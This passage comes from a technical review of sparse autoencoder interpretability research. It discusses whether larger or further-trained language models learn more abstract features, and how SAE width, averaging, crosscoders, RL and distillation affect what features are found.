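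The choice of layer uses the token that the model is about to predict, which normally isn't available beforehand, so information about that token could have influenced the features. Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-1B using the model's own most likely token instead. The count was 5,281, within the variation between random seeds. They report this check only for that model.

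The count is also stable across training text. Tripling the amount of text raised it to 5,579 for the same model, and a different text collection gave 5,300. But a standard TopK SAE of the same width, trained on layer 11, gave only 2,916. The change in method nearly doubled the number of features without any change in what the base model had learned.

Zeng and colleagues also trained a standard SAE on each layer of Llama-3.2-1B. The count was 2,815 at the first layer and 2,675 at the last, and stayed between 2,675 and 3,135 throughout. Heap and colleagues found that token entropy rises with depth in the Pythia models. If Llama behaves the same way, its later layers have more latents that cover many tokens but no more latents overall, which would make the count a poor measure of abstractness.

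### Larger models are harder to compress

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025, first released by OpenAI in 2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained SAEs on models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training set-up but differed in size. They took activations from five sixths of the way through each network and allowed 32 active latents per token. The larger the model, the more latents an SAE needed to reach the same reconstruction error. Error also fell more slowly for larger models as they added latents.

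We would expect this if larger models represented more features, and Gao and colleagues assumed that a very capable model would need a large dictionary. But larger models also have longer hidden states, which are harder to reconstruct from 32 latents whatever they contain. In pure noise, the best match among 32,768 random directions would account for about 2% of a state with 768 dimensions, but only about 0.4% of one with 4,096. Gao and colleagues mention unstructured noise as a possible reason why some error remains however wide the SAE is. Training an SAE on a random-weight copy of each model would show how much of the trend comes from size alone.

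An SAE may not recover every abstraction a model encodes. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's hidden states with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power. An SAE may therefore miss more of a large model than of a small one, and a count of latents could understate how much richer the large model is.

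### Features shared between languages

Translations are a better test of abstractness, because a latent that fires on the same sentence in English and Chinese can't be responding to spelling. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

The comparison used paragraphs on many topics and their translations into French and Chinese. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict the outputs of a model's feedforward layers. For each paragraph and its translation, the researchers recorded the sets A and B of features that fired anywhere in the text and calculated

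overlap = (features in both A and B) / (features in A or B)

The baseline was the overlap in features between unrelated paragraphs in the same languages. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were more often shared. The larger model shared more features across languages than the smaller one, and the difference was especially clear for languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. Shared names and similar spellings are therefore unlikely to explain it.

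This is fairly direct evidence that abstractness increases with size, but it comes from only two models, which may also differ in training text. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes models retrained with different proportions of English, and reports that the mix of languages shapes how a model represents them. The models formed shared representations even when no language dominated. If the larger Claude model saw more French and Chinese in training, that could account for some of its advantage.

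*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) controlled more of the conditions. It used the Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters and SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, a public collection from Google. All the SAEs had 16,384 latents, with about 10 to 20 active at a time. The texts were 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, so the script can change while every word stays the same.

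These are the average overlaps in the 27B model, for the latents active at the last token of each sentence:

| Comparison | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic letters | 0.73 |
| An English sentence and its English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian versions, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| An English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | 0.13 |

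Each sentence activates about 22 latents, so an overlap of 0.39 means that the English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share roughly 13 of them. Unrelated sentences share about 5. The overlap for sentences with matching meanings peaked at 0.57, in the lower-middle layers.

Karne reports the same pattern at all three sizes and in Llama-3.1-8B. So a model with 1 billion parameters already has features that respond to the same meaning in different languages. BLOOM-1B's latent for words meaning "boss" is further evidence of this. The smaller model probably already had some of these features, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had a larger share of them.

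Karne's other main finding is that a label such as "violent content" can make a latent look more abstract than it is. He selected latents in the 27B model that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and had labels about content. These latents failed to fire on the Serbian version up to four times as often as on a rewording in English or Russian. Part of this gap comes from the selection, which guaranteed that each latent fired on some English and Russian text. But the latents also failed to fire on Serbian in Cyrillic script up to 1.35 times as often as on the same words in Latin script. If a larger model yields more latents with abstract labels, researchers still need to test how widely those latents fire.

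### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Published SAEs differ too much for a simple comparison across models. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) uses SAEs with 24,576 latents per layer for GPT-2 Small, or 32 per dimension of the hidden state. Its SAEs for Gemma-2-9B have 16,384 latents per layer, or fewer than 5 per dimension. The GPT-2 Small SAEs use ReLU, while the Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU. A difference in the SAEs' features could come from any of these choices.

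A fair comparison would control at least the following:

| What to match or add | The mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| The SAE's training text | Crediting the model with a feature that was simply more common in the text |
| Relative depth | Comparing the last layer of a small model with an early layer of a large one |
| Dictionary width | Mistaking a wider SAE for a richer model |
| Number of active latents | Missing general features in one model because the limit was too tight |
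| A list of concepts drawn up independently of the models | Favouring the model whose dictionary supplied the list |
| A random-weight copy of every model | Mistaking an effect of size for an effect of learning |
| A linear probe at every size | Blaming the model for a concept that the SAE missed |

The models should also have seen the same training text, which makes the Pythia family a good choice. Training each SAE with several random seeds would show how much the results vary when the model stays the same.

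Using the same autoencoder width for every model puts larger models at a disadvantage, since they need more latents for the same accuracy, but increasing the width with model size raises the feature count by itself. Researchers can get around both problems by testing every model at several widths.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) uses such a grid to measure something else, the gain from scoring latents by cosine similarity. The grid covers three sizes of Qwen3, with 4, 8 or 16 latents per dimension and three seeds for each combination. The average gain was 5.3% for the 1.7B model, 11.7% for the 4B model and 9.2% for the 8B model. Across the three dictionary widths, it was 9.4%, 8.9% and 7.9%, a difference no larger than the noise between seeds. An earlier analysis had attributed the gain to dictionary size, but these results suggest that it depends on model size instead. The same design could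 show whether extra features come from the model or the dictionary.

Gemma Scope 2 would make a good starting point for comparing models of different sizes. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes the collection as covering five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with SAEs of about 16,000 or 262,000 latents at every size. The SAEs have three target ranges for the number of active latents, with 10 to 20 for the sparsest and 60 to 150 for the least sparse. These ranges are wide, so researchers would need to check the actual numbers before comparing two models. They would probably also have to train the SAEs for the random-weight copies themselves.

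The random-weight copies matter because auto-interpretability scores rose with model size even in untrained networks. Let A be the share of an SAE's latents that combine high token entropy with a good label. The contribution of learning at a given size is then

A(trained model) − A(random-weight copy)

If larger models learn more abstract features, this difference should grow with model size. An increase in A for the trained models would not be enough evidence by itself.

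The probes separate what a model encodes from what the SAE recovers. For a fixed list of concepts,

concepts with a latent = concepts a probe can read × share of those that the SAE recovers

Suppose a probe can read 60 of 100 concepts in a small model, and an SAE has latents for 30 of those. In a larger model, the probe can read 90, but the SAE still has latents for only 30. Researchers who looked only at the latents would conclude that size made no difference, even though the larger model has learned 50% more concepts.

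## What can be done when the base model is weak?

A better sparse autoencoder can recover more from a weak base model's hidden states, and averaging those states over a passage can make some abstractions easier to find. If the base model never formed an abstraction, it needs more training. Another option is to run a stronger model on the same text and extract features from its hidden states, but those features then describe the stronger model rather than the weak one.

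A linear probe helps show whether the SAE or the base model needs to change. If the probe can decode the abstraction from the hidden states, the problem is the SAE. Otherwise, a better SAE trained on the same states probably won't be enough.

| Remedy | What the SAE reads | What the features describe |
|---|---|---|
| A wider dictionary or a different loss | The same hidden states | The weak model |
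| Averaging over a passage | Averages of the same hidden states | The weak model and the mix of words in the passage |
| Further training | Hidden states of a changed model | The changed model |
| A stronger reader | Another model's representation of the text | The text and the stronger model |

### When a wider dictionary finds something new

A wider SAE may find features that a smaller one missed, or it may only split features the smaller one already had. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask separated the two cases using eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. For each latent in a larger SAE, they found the most similar decoder direction in a smaller one. They called the latent "novel" if the cosine similarity was at most 0.7, and a "reconstruction" latent if it was higher.

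They then added the latents of the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent SAE, one at a time, and measured the change in reconstruction error.

| Kind of latent | Number | Adding it lowered the error | Adding it raised the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Reconstruction latents often make the reconstruction worse because the smaller SAE already covers their direction. If a hidden state has 1 unit along some direction and two latents each add 1 unit, the rebuilt state has 2. Adding all 657 novel latents lowered the error by almost 10%.

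One of the larger SAE's novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller SAE, a latent for words like "suggest" and "note", had a cosine similarity of only 0.35. The smaller SAE's error exceeded the larger one's by 0.77 when this latent was active and by 0.48 when it wasn't, so the smaller SAE was missing something specific to the phrase. By contrast, a latent for weekdays in the 768-latent SAE split into separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the 49,152-latent SAE. This feature splitting mostly makes the description sparser.

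"Novel" here means new to the smaller SAE. GPT-2 already encoded the information, and "make sure" is barely an abstraction. Widening the SAE also has diminishing returns. Doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 latents cut the error from 2.72 to 2.22, but the last doubling, to 98,304, cut it only from 1.21 to 1.14.

Bussmann and Leask also built combined SAEs by collecting the novel latents from each size in turn and retraining the decoder. One with about 40,000 latents reconstructed the hidden states better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. But the combined SAEs use many more latents per token, and any SAE reconstructs better when more latents can be active. One with 10,485 latents had about 110 active per token, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar width. The 0.7 threshold also seems somewhat arbitrary, since 281 reconstruction latents lowered the error.

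### Reading a passage instead of a token

A token and its immediate context usually dominate the hidden state at that token. In a passage about a trial, for example, every token might have a component of length 0.2 along a "law" direction and a component of length 1 specific to its word. The word's component is then five times as strong as the law component in any single state. Averaging the states of 100 different words, whose own components are at right angles to one another, leaves the law component at 0.2 but shrinks the rest to 1/√100, or 0.1. The law component is then twice as strong as everything else.

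The average contains no information that the 100 states lacked, but an SAE can use some of it more easily. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, tested this idea with five kinds of SAE:

- *BatchTopK* reconstructs the state of each token.
- *Temporal* also reconstructs single tokens, but its loss rewards similar latent values on neighbouring tokens.
- *Mean-Chunk* averages the states in a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens and reconstructs the average.
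- *Cross-Chunk* takes the average for one chunk and predicts the average for a neighbouring chunk of the same document.
- *Joint-Chunk* does both.

All five sparse autoencoders took their input from layer 21 of the same unchanged model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Each had 65,536 latents, with about 128 active at a time, and was trained on the same billion tokens of text.

Cross-Chunk makes the largest change to the loss. If μ_A and μ_B are the averages for two neighbouring chunks, and g stands for encoding followed by decoding, its main loss is

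½(‖g(μ_A) − μ_B‖² + ‖g(μ_B) − μ_A‖²)

The base model processes the chunks separately, so attention can't carry information from one chunk into the other's average. The chunks' common subject helps to predict chunk B, but a detail that occurs only in chunk A doesn't. Prediction therefore favors what the chunks share, while ordinary reconstruction doesn't.

To measure abstractness, Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 latents from each dictionary. They showed a language model ten passages that strongly activated each latent. A latent passed if at least six passages shared a meaning or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain the pattern. The pass rate was 17.2% for BatchTopK, 16.8% for Temporal and 34.8% for Mean-Chunk. Averaging alone doubled the rate, while Temporal's change to the loss did not raise it.

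The base model was the same throughout, so the difference must come from how the SAEs extract features from it. This is evidence against the simplest version of the broad claim, that the base model alone determines how abstract the features are.

The chunk-level SAEs were also better than the token-level ones at finding related passages. The task was to match a chunk with another from the same document, chosen from 749 candidates of equal length. The two chunks shared few words. Cross-Chunk ranked the correct candidate in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for Temporal, the better of the two token-level SAEs.

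Wang and colleagues chose one latent per SAE to detect backtracking, where a text drops one plan and tries another. They then tested these latents on passages that describe backtracking without words such as "wait". Mean-Chunk's latent detected 66% of the passages, while the latents from the two token-level SAEs each detected under 5%. The researchers had set each latent's threshold so that at most 5% of ordinary documents would pass it, so the token-level latents did no better than they might on unrelated text.

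However, the test favours the chunk-level SAEs. The researchers had language models write passages that avoided the words that had triggered the token-level latents, but they did not tailor the passages to Mean-Chunk in the same way. On the original passages, which could contain such words, Temporal had the best recall across the five kinds of reasoning tested. Language models also judged the latents.

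### What averaging adds without any learning

Averaging hidden states over each passage could produce topic latents even in an untrained network, because passages on the same topic use many of the same words. The states for different words in a random network can be nearly at right angles, but if two passages each contain 100 distinct words and share 30 of them, their averages have a cosine similarity of about 0.3. If both passages are about law, an SAE could activate the same latent for both, and a person might well label it "law".

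Such a latent would cover many words without depending on the base model's training, so the random-weight control matters more for chunk-level SAEs than for ordinary ones. A latent that activates on backtracking even when the usual words are absent would be harder to explain this way, because the passages come from different situations and share less vocabulary.

Qwen3.5-9B-Base is also a strong model. The experiment shows that token-level SAEs can fail to recover a capable model's abstractions, but we don't know how much averaging would help with a model the size of Pythia-70M. We also don't know how much such a model would benefit from choosing a layer for each token, as ScopeSAE does. Like averaging, this changes the SAE's input without changing the model.

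### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Further training can change the model's hidden states. More pre-training should help a model whose training stopped early, since most emergent features in Pythia formed after step 1,000. Researchers use crosscoders to look for new features from fine-tuning, which trains a finished model on a narrower set of tasks.

The method is the same as for checkpoints, with the pre-trained model and the fine-tuned model as the two sources. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, summarise the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors in one number:

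Δ = ½ (1 + (chat length − pre-trained length) / the larger of the two)

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, using the usual sparsity penalty. Each latent has one vector for each model, and its score compares their lengths. A latent scores 0.5 if the lengths are equal. It scores 1 if its vector for the pre-trained model has length zero, in which case it looks like something the model learned during chat training. They found 3,176 latents with scores of at least 0.9, but most turned out not to be specific to the chat model.

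The penalty creates false novelties in two ways. One is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the pre-trained model, along the same direction. If the latent fires at strength 1, a decoder vector of length r costs

(strength − r)² + λr

The best length for each vector is the concept's strength in that model minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, the chat vector gets a length of 0.8 and the pre-trained vector gets zero. The latent therefore scores 1, even though the pre-trained model already had the concept at a tenth of the strength. For the same reason, using crosscoders with this penalty on checkpoints could make weak features seem to appear later than they did.

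The other is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept as two latents that each look exclusive to one model. Suppose both models have a concept at strength 1. Ignoring the slight shrinkage, one shared latent incurs a penalty proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. Two latents, one for each model, incur a penalty of 1 each, so the loss is the same and the crosscoder can use either representation. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with directions that matched perfectly.

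To detect shrinkage and decoupling, they calculated how much to scale each latent's contribution to the chat model's states so that it best fit the pre-trained model's states. They did this separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction of those states and for its error. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the error, while decoupling leaves it in the part that other latents reconstruct.

A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoided both problems, because it puts no direct penalty on the length of a vector and because two latents for one concept would use up two of the limited number of active latents. Its chat-specific latents included several for refusing requests, one for false statements by the user and one for questions about the model's own experiences. About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

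These latents also affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues added some of them to the pre-trained model's states and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of a response, the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 latents closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's normal predictions, while the other half closed 6%.

Even so, a chat-specific latent may not be a new abstraction, because the method can't distinguish a concept learned during fine-tuning from an old one that now fires in different places. A latent for false statements by the user, for instance, could combine an old feature for falsehood with a new marker for the user's turn.

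### Does reasoning training add features?

Developers train models to reason in two main ways. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward for good ones. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates solutions from another source. This is called distillation when the source is a stronger model.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained the same two Qwen models with both RL and supervised training on the same data. For Qwen2.5-7B, both methods raised accuracy on a set of math problems from 40% to about 70%. On questions about everyday knowledge, accuracy stayed near 76% after RL but fell from 78% to 30% after supervised training.

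Crosscoders showed that most features were shared with the pre-trained model after both supervised training and RL. Supervised training quickly added many specialised features, while RL made fewer and more gradual changes. But Shi and colleagues used the kind of penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise, so some of the specialised features may be old ones that became stronger. Their intervention results are less vulnerable to this problem. The pre-trained model performed better, even on unseen tasks, when they strengthened a small set of features that RL had made more active, so it could already use those directions.

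Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked how much of a reasoning model's advantage they could rebuild inside the pre-trained model. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a very small SAE, usually with 5 to 15 latents, on sentence averages of the reasoning model's hidden states. The latents serve as categories of reasoning step, such as checking a result.
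2. For each category, train a vector that pushes the pre-trained model towards the reasoning model's next token when added to its hidden states.
3. Let the pre-trained model write. Where its next token differs from the reasoning model's, use the SAE to pick a category and add that vector.

The measure is the share of the accuracy gap between the two models that this hybrid closes. On average it closed about 76% of the gap for four RL-trained models, but only 11% for four distilled ones. These are some of the results on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems:

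| Pre-trained model | Further training | Accuracy before | Hybrid | Accuracy after | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | RL | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

The two 32B rows are the best comparison, because they share a pre-trained model and their gaps are nearly equal. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation changes the steps themselves. Among the distilled models, the hybrid closed more of the gap when the model was larger, perhaps because larger pre-trained models already have more of the steps.

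For the RL-trained models, the vectors were active on only about 5% to 12% of tokens, and replacing them with random directions made the hybrid worse than the pre-trained model alone. But the hybrid relies heavily on the reasoning model, which runs alongside it and determines where to intervene. The vectors were also fitted to the reasoning model's outputs. As Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, the low figures for distillation could also mean that a few vectors can't capture what distillation changed.

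If their reading is right, RL is of limited use for a weak model. It raised the smallest model's score by 9 points and the 32B model's by 35, as we would expect if RL mainly uses what the model already has. Distillation raised the 1.5B model's score by 27 points, and vectors in the pre-trained model recovered almost none of that gain. Distillation may therefore be the better way to give a weak model features it lacks.

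But distillation also seems to reuse existing directions. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking in a distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the original Llama on the distilled model's solutions, averaged its hidden states shortly before each instance of backtracking, and subtracted its overall average hidden state. Adding the resulting direction to the distilled model's hidden states made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, but adding it to the original Llama's had no such effect.

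The two results are compatible because the pre-trained model had the direction but did not use it for backtracking, so adding a vector to that model could not produce the behaviour. In terms of the four senses of "encoded", fine-tuning changed how the model uses the direction more than whether the direction exists. This evidence comes from one pair of models, and the direction is a poor detector of backtracking because it is present across much of the text and backtracking sometimes occurs without it.

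Researchers can also reserve some of a crosscoder's latents for each model. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare et al., 2026) does this for Qwen2.5-3B and a version trained with RL to call software tools. Strengthening a single reserved latent raised the share of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points on 40 test prompts. A crosscoder without reserved latents needed 33 latents for a similar gain.

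The reserved latents are exclusive to the RL model by design, so their exclusivity isn't evidence that RL created new features. When Shportko and colleagues penalised the reserved latents, part of the skill seemed to move into the shared ones. Strengthening shared latents also improved tool choice by up to 62.5 points.

One could directly test whether fine-tuning helps by training matching SAEs on a weak model before and after fine-tuning, then checking whether the share of well-labelled latents with high token entropy rises.

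### Letting a stronger model read the text

Researchers who want to know what a collection of texts contains can train an SAE on whole-text embeddings, as Peng and colleagues did, instead of using the weak model.

These SAEs can also generate hypotheses about data. Suppose a newspaper has 10,000 headlines and knows how many readers clicked on each. A researcher embeds the headlines, trains an SAE on the vectors and looks for latents whose activity predicts clicks. A language model might label one of them "asks the reader a question". The hypothesis is that such headlines get more clicks, which the researcher can test on new headlines.

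*BehaviorBox*, a method for comparing language models, adds the models' output probabilities to the SAE's input. Suppose a weak model gives the correct word a probability of 0.2 in sentences about imagined situations, such as "if I were rich", while a strong model gives it 0.7. An SAE that receives both the embedding and these probabilities can form a latent for such sentences, which shows where the weak model does worse.

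We can write the latent values as

f = g(embedding of the text, weak model's probability, strong model's probability)

The weak model contributes only one number for each word. These numbers can be used to detect that the model does badly on imagined situations, but the information that groups sentences about such situations together comes mainly from the embedding. When only embeddings are used, the features don't depend on the weak model at all. The autoencoder can still recover only information present in its input, which is now the embedding model's vectors.

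A stronger model can still supply labels for studying the weak one. If one of the stronger model's latents fires on sentences about imagined situations, researchers can train a linear probe to predict those firings from the weak model's hidden states. Success on new sentences would show that the property is linearly readable from those states. Training the same kind of probe on a copy of the weak model with random weights would show how much of that success comes from individual words such as "if" and "were".
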